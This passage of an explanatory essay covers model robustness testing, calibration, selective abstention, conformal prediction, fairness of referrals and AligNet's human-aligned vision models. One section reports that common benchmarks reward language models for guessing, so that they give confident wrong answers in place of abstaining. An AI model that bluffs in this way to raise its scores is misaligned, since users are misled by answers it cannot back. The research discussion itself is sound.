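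In practice nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and accept a small chance of being wrong. Under the 3/n rule, if all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that pA is at least 0.997, which limits the radius to 1.37 when σ is 0.5. Using 10,000 copies raises the limit only to 1.72, and the model must process all of those copies for each image the tester wants to certify.

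More noise would increase the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly with σ at 0.25, but only 44 per cent with σ at 1. Those figures are old, but anyone who uses smoothing still has to choose a noise level and accept its effect on ordinary cases.

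### What adversarial training costs

Developers usually make a model withstand attacks through adversarial training, in which they generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the correct answers to them. This tends to lower clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, but papers on robust models rarely show by how much. Bunzel (2026) points out in *VanillaBench* that a company that reads of a robust model with 84 per cent clean accuracy can't tell whether it is giving up 2 points or 10.

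Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, with ordinary models of the same or similar design. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. All figures below are averages.

| Images and permitted change | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
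| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

The last column is the safer comparison. For 94 of the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design and used the figure for a closely related one instead. Even the exact matches may differ in more than adversarial training, because the figures for ordinary models come from other developers, who may have trained their models differently.

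The best robust model for the first kind of change classifies 93.6 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 75.3 per cent under attack. It therefore gets about 6 images in 100 wrong without an attack, and attacks succeed on another 18. The best ordinary model is right on 99.5 per cent of unaltered images, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many errors on them.

Whether adversarial training is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. If we use the averages in the first row and assume that an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, adversarial training reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about one image in eight. If an error caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one in seventy. Attacks might be more frequent than that at a bank that screens photographs of cheques, but probably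 not on a hospital ward.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has been shrinking. On ImageNet, new robust models averaged 25 points below the best ordinary model in 2019 and just under 14 points below it in 2024. The leaderboard has no newer models, so the gap may now be smaller. These figures don't measure whether adversarial training also makes a model judge images more as people do.

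### Attacks and tools go out of date

Critics of this view point out that a fixed set of attacks includes only those its designers knew about. Talluri describes a later attack that did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models. Another defence uses an image generator to clean up each picture before it reaches the model. It looked strong until researchers calculated its gradients correctly. In both cases, the testers had improved their methods without any change to the models.

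Software for testing robustness can also become outdated. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 such tools. Only five were active on 21 January 2026, meaning that someone had changed the main version of the code in the previous 180 days. The estimated median time before a tool became inactive was just over 40 months. CleverHans, one of the best-known tools, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars on GitHub. An inactive tool may still run well, but a model that passes its tests may not have been tested against newer attacks.

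Supporters can reply that this is a reason to repeat the tests and to let testers design attacks for each defence. They can also point to certificates, which stay valid as long as the model and the threat model stay the same, but these answer the objection only for alterations inside the threat model. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues compared 16 defended models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Judged by the worst result across the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. A model can therefore withstand the kind of change its developers prepared for and do very badly against others.

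### Small pixel changes and real ones

The other main objection is that real conditions seldom resemble a small change to every pixel. The Covid-19 detectors failed when somebody swapped a laterality marker, which changes a few pixels a lot. If a swap turned 200 pixels from black to white, the change would have a length of about 14, more than twenty times the radius of 0.64. Moving a patient slightly changes even more of the image. A certificate for small changes would not have revealed either problem.

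One answer is to choose a different threat model. Matheson describes a 2018 paper in which researchers made a driverless car's vision model misread a stop sign by putting a black-and-white sticker on the sign. Testers can search for the worst sticker much as they search for the worst small change. They can also search over markers or the position of the shoulders, if somebody has thought of those features. DeGrave and colleagues thought of them only after studying what their models responded to. Stress tests therefore work best alongside methods that help testers guess what a model might be relying on.

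Testing small changes is still right when somebody stands to gain from a mistake. A fraudster who alters a document can try thousands of versions and choose the one that works, so the bank should expect the worst case. Nobody chooses the noise in an X-ray to mislead a clinic, so graded and combined tests are more relevant there, although it would take evidence from the field to show whether good results in them predict fewer failures in use.

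People who prefer to judge a model by its track record could add that the rule is wasteful. If a model has been right on 5,000 foggy images, it would be odd to ignore it in fog because no one has stress-tested it there. This seems correct, and it suggests that a good record in a given condition should be able to extend the range in which the model is trusted. Where there is neither a test nor a record, passing the case to a person takes some time but doesn't require giving up the model.

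### Writing the range into the conditions of use

Test results help the people who use a model only if somebody translates them into rules. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that the Act doesn't specify how to audit a claim of robustness. They drew up 44 requirements for such audits, 43 of them from a review of 74 studies. In a survey of 128 practitioners, 81 per cent of the ratings were in agreement with the requirements. This suggests that people in the field find the list sensible, though only 8 per cent of those invited replied. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits.

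Several of the requirements concern what an auditor should write down. The report should identify the system, the changes tested, the result required, the intended use and the uses that are unsuitable. It should justify whatever it leaves out and list the events that call for a new test. It should also name any outside software or services that the system depends on, and explain how far the auditor could examine them. For an X-ray detector, the conditions of use might look like this (all the details are invented):

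| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2 of the detector, with the hospital's own image-compression software |
| Intended use | A second opinion on upright frontal X-rays of adults; a radiologist makes the diagnosis |
| Changes tested | Blur and underexposure at levels 1 to 4, separately and together |
| Test images | 2,000 from the hospital's two scanners, including 300 of patients with the disease |
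| Required result | Detects at least 90 per cent of patients with the disease at each accepted setting |
| Accepted range | Either change alone up to level 3; both together up to level 2 |
| Not tested | Deliberate tampering, patients lying down, children, other scanners |
| Outside the range | The software withholds the score and the radiologist reads the image alone |
| New test needed | After any update to the detector or the compression software, or a change of scanner |
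| Test tools | Name, version, settings and date |

If the detector found 270 of the 300 patients, its true detection rate could easily be a few points below 90 per cent. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at least 90 per cent, the auditor would want the detector to find about 280. The auditor would need more patients to make separate claims for each scanner, since each scanner would contribute only some of the 300.

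The accepted range should also stop at the settings the auditor tested. A good result with both changes at level 2 doesn't show what happens when one is at level 2 and the other is at level 3, so the table excludes that combination unless the auditor tests it.

Staff must be able to tell whether a new image falls within the tested range. Software can measure blur and exposure before the detector runs, and a radiographer can see whether the patient is standing. Tampering is harder to spot because a well-made adversarial example looks like an ordinary X-ray. If the hospital is worried about tampering, the conditions should also specify who can alter an image between the scanner and the detector.

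## The view that a model should say when it does not know

The conditions of use for an X-ray detector can list only the problems that somebody has thought of. An image with normal blur and exposure may show an implant that no tester had seen. People who hold this view want the model to flag each such case as it comes in, so that staff can deal with it even if nobody knows why it is difficult.

A warning that the model does not know would also help people judge single answers, for which averages are of little use. If a model that reads medical images is less confident when it is wrong, a doctor can accept its confident answers and read the other images herself. The view therefore depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

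### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct. Of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be right. To check this, testers sort answers into bands of similar confidence and work out the accuracy in each band. Suppose a detector has answered 1,000 cases and, for simplicity, every answer in a band has the same confidence:

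| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 392 | 98% | 1 point |
| 0.95 | 300 | 258 | 86% | 9 points |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 70% | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.056

A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence is useful. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that answers "no disease" with 98 per cent confidence for every patient has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't identify any of the sick ones. Gaps between confidence and accuracy can also cancel out within a confidence band, for example if a model is overconfident about older patients and underconfident about younger ones.

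This detector is overconfident in every band. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, cites evidence that modern neural networks can be sharply overconfident and often need correcting after training. Temperature scaling is one of the simplest corrections. A network first calculates a score z for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

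The temperature T is normally 1. A larger T brings the scores closer together, which lowers the model's confidence. Developers choose the T that makes the known answers to held-back cases most probable overall. If the detector chooses between two answers, the best T for the cases above is about 1.42. The four confidence levels become 0.96, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57, and the calibration error falls to 0.023.

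Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer the model gives. With two possible answers, it also doesn't change how cases rank by confidence. If the detector assigned higher confidence to a wrong diagnosis than to a right one, it will still do so after scaling.

### When an answer is worth its risk

Calibrated confidence lets a hospital compare the cost of answering with the cost of passing the case to a radiologist. Suppose an error costs 10, a referral costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 10(1 − p). Answering is cheaper than referring when

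10(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.9

For other costs, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a referral to the cost of an error. Doku credits Chow's 1970 work with setting out the trade-off between errors and rejections when each rejection has a stated cost.

The rule can fail when the model's confidence is inaccurate. In the table above, the answers with a confidence of 0.95 appear to qualify, at an expected cost of 0.5 each. But only 86 per cent of them are right, so their average cost is 1.4 and the hospital would do better to refer them all. Temperature scaling lowers their confidence to 0.89, and the rule then refers them.

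Different errors can carry different penalties. If the penalty is 50 for a missed disease and 5 for a false alarm, the detector should answer "no disease" only above 98 per cent confidence, but it can answer "disease" above 80 per cent. It should refer everyone whose probability of disease is between 2 and 80 per cent. The calculation assumes a fixed penalty for each referral, so it needs changing if the radiologist is likely to make mistakes too.

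### Tests that reward guessing

Language models face the same choice between answering and abstaining, but the tests that developers use to compare them usually score a wrong answer no lower than an abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

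Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". Because an error scores the same as abstaining, Chow's threshold falls to zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

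Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, and the expected score for answering is

p − 9(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. This is the hospital's rule again: compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and an error loses 10. Kalai and colleagues want these instructions added to the main benchmarks, because developers could ignore a separate test for hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) while the headline scores still rewarded guessing.

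The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this idea with 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the safeguard improved every model's score at every error penalty tested.

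The models abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, but still not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90 per cent of the model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. The experiment tested one kind of question and one safeguard, with each model on its default settings, so it is better evidence about the incentive than about which model is most overconfident.

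OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. This is true, but a model that never answered anything would also avoid them. A user needs to know how many questions the model still answers at an acceptable error rate.

### The trade-off between errors and answers

Coverage is the share of cases a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the coverage and, if the confidence is any good, the selective risk. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. The detector with 1,000 cases gives four points on such a curve, using its original confidence and the same costs as before:

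| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Cost of errors and referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 680 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 50 | 7.1% | 800 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 110 | 12.2% | 1,200 |
| 0.60 | 100% | 155 | 15.5% | 1,550 |

Without the detector, the hospital would refer all 1,000 cases, at a cost of 1,000. Using the detector costs more than that if it answers every case, but about a third less if it answers only the 40 per cent it is surest about.

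If the detector ranked its answers perfectly, all 845 correct ones would come before the 155 errors, and the selective risk would stay at zero until coverage reached 84.5 per cent. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall from ideal performance into several parts, including poor ranking, the limits of the model, and noise that no model could remove. A developer who knows which part is largest can avoid wasting effort. For example, recalibrating the detector would not fix errors caused by poor ranking.

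Doku gives the exact condition under which raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy. For any two confidence levels, the answers between them must be no more accurate, on average, than the answers above the higher level. A hospital can check this on held-back cases before it installs the detector.

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing Chow, that when a model chooses from a fixed list of answers and has calibrated probabilities, the highest probability is the best possible score for deciding when to abstain. A good score is harder to find for free text, because many different sentences can express the same answer. One option is semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when developers run it several times on the same question.

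Comparisons between models can be misleading if the models abstain at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, and another that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but also far fewer correct ones. These figures don't show which model is better at knowing when to abstain, since the second might also get 99 per cent right if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison therefore needs equal coverage (the share of questions answered), or the area under the whole risk–coverage curve, where a smaller area is better.

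Zhang and colleagues compared, at equal coverage, two ways of making a language model abstain: training it to decline questions, or leaving it unchanged and withholding its answers when a separate confidence score is too low. For the first, they tested TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers, penalises errors and scores abstentions in between. On average, 84.3 per cent of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6 per cent when answers were withheld by semantic entropy, but only 59.5 per cent with a basic score taken from the model's own word probabilities. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than semantic entropy, but only because the training had also improved the model's answers.

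This suggests training a model for accuracy alone and setting the threshold afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues did so, the average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, though their method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The more useful advantage may be that a user can move an external threshold at any time, whereas TruthRL's coverage hardly changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

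### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on past cases may have done so partly by luck. Researchers have long looked for ways to allow for this. Doku reports that El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) identified conditions under which a low selective risk can be guaranteed, and that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to give deep neural networks a rejection rule that meets a target risk.

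Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the idea to language models. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a calibration set, which is a collection of held-back questions with known answers, and record an uncertainty score for each response and whether it was right.
2. For each threshold under consideration, count the responses it would accept and the errors among them.
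3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at that threshold.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most responses while keeping the bound within the target.

Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. A hospital that tries four thresholds and wants to be 95 per cent sure of its choice can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by four and use a 98.75 per cent bound for each.

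Suppose this hospital wants a selective risk of at most 5 per cent and uses the detector's 1,000 cases as its calibration set. At the strictest threshold, the detector made 8 errors in 400 answers. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on its error rate is about 4.2 per cent, so this threshold passes. At the next threshold, the observed error rate alone was 7.1 per cent, which exceeds the limit. The detector may therefore answer only the 40 per cent of cases in which it is most confident. A simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, adds a margin of √(ln(1/0.0125)/(2 × 400)) to the observed 2 per cent. This gives 9.4 per cent, so the hospital would have to reject every threshold.

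Dong and Shinnou found a similar difference when they tested seven fairly small language models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They split the questions randomly into calibration and test sets 100 times. With a target error rate of 5 per cent, the simpler bound gave no acceptable threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The exact bound gave one in every split for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 62 per cent of the test questions with an error rate of 4.0 per cent. For Vicuna-7B, the exact bound failed in 99 splits. A user left without a threshold can use a better model or uncertainty score, collect more calibration data, or accept a higher error rate.

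The guarantee is proven only for a list of thresholds that the user fixes in advance, with a correction for the list's length. The published algorithm instead tries every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a threshold and makes no correction. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that procedure normally stops at the first threshold that fails, whereas their algorithm continues. The test results are mostly within the targets, so the method may work well in practice, but a hospital that needs the guarantee should use the version in the proof. The guarantee also depends on how the user defines an error. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted a response as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, which is not quite the same as being true.

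### Conformal prediction

A model that is unsure can give several possible answers instead of abstaining. Conformal prediction turns the model's scores into sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants at most 10 per cent of the sets to omit the true diagnosis, and has 99 calibration patients who each had pneumonia, Covid-19 or neither.

1. For each patient, the hospital subtracts the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 0.7, the score is 0.3. High scores mean that the model did badly.
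2. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. In general, with n cases and an error allowance α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, these are the diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.15.

If a patient's three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, the set contains only one diagnosis, and the hospital might act on it. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the set contains all three, which amounts to a referral.

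The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores. The set misses the true diagnosis only if that score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10 per cent. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, but a poor model will produce large sets.

The promised 90 per cent set coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. The long-run coverage for any one cut-off typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points in either direction with 99 patients, and by about 1 point with 999. With 99 patients, the hospital could meet an error allowance of 0.5 per cent only by listing all three diagnoses for everyone, because the cut-off would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores.

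The 90 per cent also applies to all the sets together, so a doctor can't use it to judge how far to trust a set with one diagnosis. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new patients get all three diagnoses and the other 600 get one. A set of all three always contains the right diagnosis, so all of the 100 or so errors fall among the 600, and about one in six of the single diagnoses is wrong. If the hospital intends to act on single answers, it should control the selective risk instead, which is why Dong and Shinnou chose that target for question answering.

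Conformal risk control extends the method to errors that come in degrees. Doku credits it to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024). Suppose a model marks suspicious areas on a scan and the hospital wants to limit the average share of diseased tissue that it misses. Lowering the model's threshold marks more of the scan, so the share missed can only fall or stay the same, and the method relies on this. If the loss for each scan is between 0 and 1, the hospital uses the highest threshold that satisfies

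(total loss on the n calibration scans + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 scans and α = 0.1, the total loss can be at most 9. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next scan. If each loss is 0 or 1, the model must succeed on at least 90 of the 99 scans, just as in ordinary conformal prediction.

Both methods, like Dong and Shinnou's, assume that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. A hospital that calibrates in summer and uses the model during a winter flu outbreak has probably violated this assumption. The software will still produce prediction sets, but the 90 per cent guarantee no longer applies. Doku also found that confidence scores can become poor predictors of error when conditions drift.

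### Who gets the errors and the referrals

An average guarantee can also hide poor results for a small group. Suppose 5 per cent of patients belong to a group whose sets contain the true diagnosis only half the time. Overall coverage is still 90 per cent if everyone else's sets contain the true diagnosis just over 92 per cent of the time.

Abstention can make a model less accurate for the people it already serves worst. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines five image and text datasets on which models were known to take shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and then miss the patients who have fluid but no tube. Detection matters most for these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated.

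Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 such patients and wrong about 40. It is highly confident in 20 of the correct answers but in 30 of the errors, because it treats the missing tube as strong evidence that there is no fluid. If it answers only when it is highly confident, its accuracy for this group falls from 60 to 40 per cent. When a model relies on a shortcut, its confidence need not fall in the cases where the shortcut fails. The Covid-19 detectors had the same weakness, since swapping a marker could make them much more confident without any change in the patient's lungs.

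Jones and colleagues found that abstention improved average accuracy on all five collections, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or got worse. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, while the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 per cent. On the other three collections, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

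Their remedy is to reduce the differences in accuracy between groups before the model starts to abstain. They used a training method called group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the worst results. The trained models were about equally accurate for every group when they answered everything, and abstention then improved accuracy for all groups. But the method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they may not have this information or may not have thought of the group that matters.

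Small groups may also get more referrals than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so sending uncertain cases to people is not neutral. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, show how this could arise in Adult, a standard dataset of 45,222 people. They grouped people who were identical on every recorded feature, and found that 37 per cent of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 per cent of white people. They argue that a model with a confidence threshold would therefore abstain most often on minorities, though they didn't measure whether it does.

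Whether extra referrals are unfair depends on what happens next. If a radiologist reads the image the same afternoon, the patient may be better off than someone who gets the model's answer, but a patient who has to wait three weeks is probably worse off.

O'Neill and Costello propose a model that abstains when the data rule out giving everyone in a group the same answer. It doesn't abstain merely because a group is small, and it also uses evidence from the larger groups to which the same people belong. In one group of 126 criminal defendants, 45 per cent reoffended within two years, but three ordinary models predicted that none of them would. The proposed model abstains, because predicting the same outcome for everyone would be wrong for at least 45 per cent of the group.

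This is a sensible reason to abstain, but the model gave no answer for 50.4 per cent of the people in the Adult dataset and about 10 per cent in each of two other datasets. It was more accurate than the ordinary models on the cases it did answer. However, O'Neill and Costello built and scored it on the same full data and left testing on held-back cases for future work, so its accuracy on new people could be lower.

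A simpler precaution is for a hospital to report coverage and selective risk separately for each group. It could also set a separate conformal cut-off for each group, but it would then need enough calibration patients from every group, which is likely to be hardest for small ones. Separate figures would also help to expose deliberate misuse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse not to serve certain people. A lender's error rate would look fine if it did this, because abstentions don't count as errors. To detect the misuse, an auditor would have to compare how often the lender abstained for each group.

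## The view that a model should judge as people do

Some people want models to group and weigh things roughly as people do, so that users can tell where a model is likely to go wrong. Radiologists don't diagnose Covid-19 from the lettering on an X-ray, so they couldn't have guessed that swapping a laterality marker, the letter that shows left or right, would mislead the Covid-19 detectors.

### Errors that people can foresee

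Suppose detectors A and B each misread 50 of 1,000 X-rays. A makes 40 of its errors on the 100 images that radiologists find difficult, while B makes only 5 there. If a radiologist rereads those 100 images and gets them all right, 10 of A's errors and 45 of B's remain. The detectors are equally accurate, but A is much easier to supervise because staff know which answers to check.

Human-like errors are also easier to dispute. If a model mistakes the shadow of a rib for an infection, a radiologist can point to the shadow and explain why it is harmless. If the diagnosis depended instead on the position of the patient's shoulders, a doctor would have trouble objecting, because nobody would know that it did.

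The argument depends on the radiologist knowing which images are difficult and reading them better than the model does. Her review helps less when she makes the same mistakes as the model. If she and detector A are both confidently wrong about the same 40 images, she won't choose them for checking, and wouldn't correct them if she did.

Supporters also argue that human concepts already work under new conditions. Someone who has seen a few breeds of dog can usually recognise another breed, even in a drawing or in fog. A model that used similar concepts might stay accurate under similar changes.

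### How people and machines generalize

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in cognitive science and computer science on this difference. It uses "generalization" for three things: the process of forming a general rule from examples, the rule itself, and the use of that rule on new cases. People and statistical models use different processes, so they end up with different rules, which give different results on new cases.

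A medical student learns that infection can fill parts of the lung with fluid, which shows up as a pale area on a scan, and she expects this on any scanner. People draw on causal explanations like this and on common sense, so they can learn from a few examples, combine familiar ideas in new ways and cope with noise. A statistical model mostly learns correlations. It can handle far more data than a person and find patterns too complex to put into words, but there is no general guarantee that these patterns will hold outside the data it learned from. Large language models have narrowed the gap in one respect, because they can often learn a new task from a few examples.

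Both people and language models also generalize too far, people by stereotyping and models by hallucinating. Ilievski and colleagues write that a human expert can easily catch a language model's false statements, but many users ask a model because they are not experts.

Their review covers a third approach, in which a program compares each new case with stored examples. The program can cope well with changed conditions if it has a good measure of which cases are alike. AligNet is an attempt to give vision models a more human measure of similarity.

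### How AligNet works

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) presents AligNet as a way to adjust already trained vision models. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint of the same title.

A vision model turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare these representations with human judgement using the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model picks which of three images fits least well with the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

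To get a model's answer, researchers calculate the similarity S of each pair of images by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the results. The model's probability that images a and b are the closest pair is

exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc))

and the remaining image, c, is then the odd one out. If the similarities are 2 for cat and fox, 1 for cat and starfish, and 0 for fox and starfish, the model picks the starfish with a probability of 67 per cent, the fox with 24 and the cat with 9.

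AligNet has three steps:

1. The researchers fit a teacher model to human choices. They start with SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and their captions, and leave it unchanged except for an added layer that stretches and shifts its representations. They adjust this layer to fit THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. A penalty discourages changes that would disturb what the model already knows about close neighbours.
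2. The teacher generates new judgements. The researchers sort about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into clusters that the teacher treats as similar. They then draw ten million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and record the teacher's probabilities for each set.
3. Other vision models, called students, learn to reproduce those probabilities. A second penalty keeps each student close to its original state, so that it doesn't forget its earlier training.

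The teacher learns how people's answers divide as well as which answer is most common. Each answer in THINGS is a single choice, so the researchers use a statistical model to estimate the probabilities behind the choices. They then reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's probabilities p and the teacher's probabilities q:

Σ p ln(p/q)

Suppose people pick the starfish 70 per cent of the time, the fox 20 and the cat 10. The model in the example above has a divergence of 0.006. A model with probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent also picks the starfish, but its divergence is 0.59, because it is far more certain than people are.

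The students have to be trained through a teacher because THINGS contains so few images. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students directly on THINGS, they almost always became worse at recognising ImageNet photographs from one example per category.

### Agreement with people

To test the student models, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Each set of three images showed three different kinds of thing, three of the same kind, or two of one kind and one of another. The table gives the share of sets on which seven student models chose the same image as most people.

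| Images in the set | Before AligNet | After AligNet | One person compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All the same kind | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The models improved most on sets of three items of different kinds. The Max Planck Society's press release *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) reports a relative improvement of up to 93.5 per cent. That figure comes from one model, which rose from 35.45 to 68.60 per cent after starting barely above the 33 per cent that guessing would give.

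Two of the results after AligNet are higher than the human figures beside them, which means that the models predict the majority's choice better than a typical individual does. It doesn't mean that they see better than people, because the only correct answer in these sets is the one most people give.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Across three kinds of sets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from below 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5. Response time is only a rough guide to doubt, since its correlation with how much people disagreed was between 0.33 and 0.44.

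The researchers also trained a student without the human answers and found the 200 pairs of images for which its similarity scores differed most from the AligNet student's. Images chosen this way are called controversial stimuli. They asked 49 people to rate how alike the pairs were in content. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet student scored as more similar.

### Few examples, new conditions and unfamiliar inputs

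AligNet also made the students better at ordinary recognition. Given one labelled example per category, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. With ten examples, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points for a small model, 6.3 for a medium one and 8.3 for a large one.

But students that learned from a teacher without the human answers did nearly as well, so most of this gain did not come from human judgement. Adding those answers raised accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations, usually by a small amount. They mattered much more for agreement with people, which reached only 49 to 59 per cent without them on sets of three different kinds. So a model can become much more human in its judgements of similarity while getting only slightly better at learning from few examples.

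Muttenthaler and colleagues measured robustness to distribution shift with four tests in which a model learns a category from some of its members and must recognise others. For example, it might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. All the students improved on all four tests. On one, some students did better than their teacher, which the researchers take as a hint that the human answers matter more on that test.

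The results on altered or unusual images were mixed:

| Test images | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs that models tend to get wrong | +5.6 points |
| Noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded photographs | +1.8 points |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 points |

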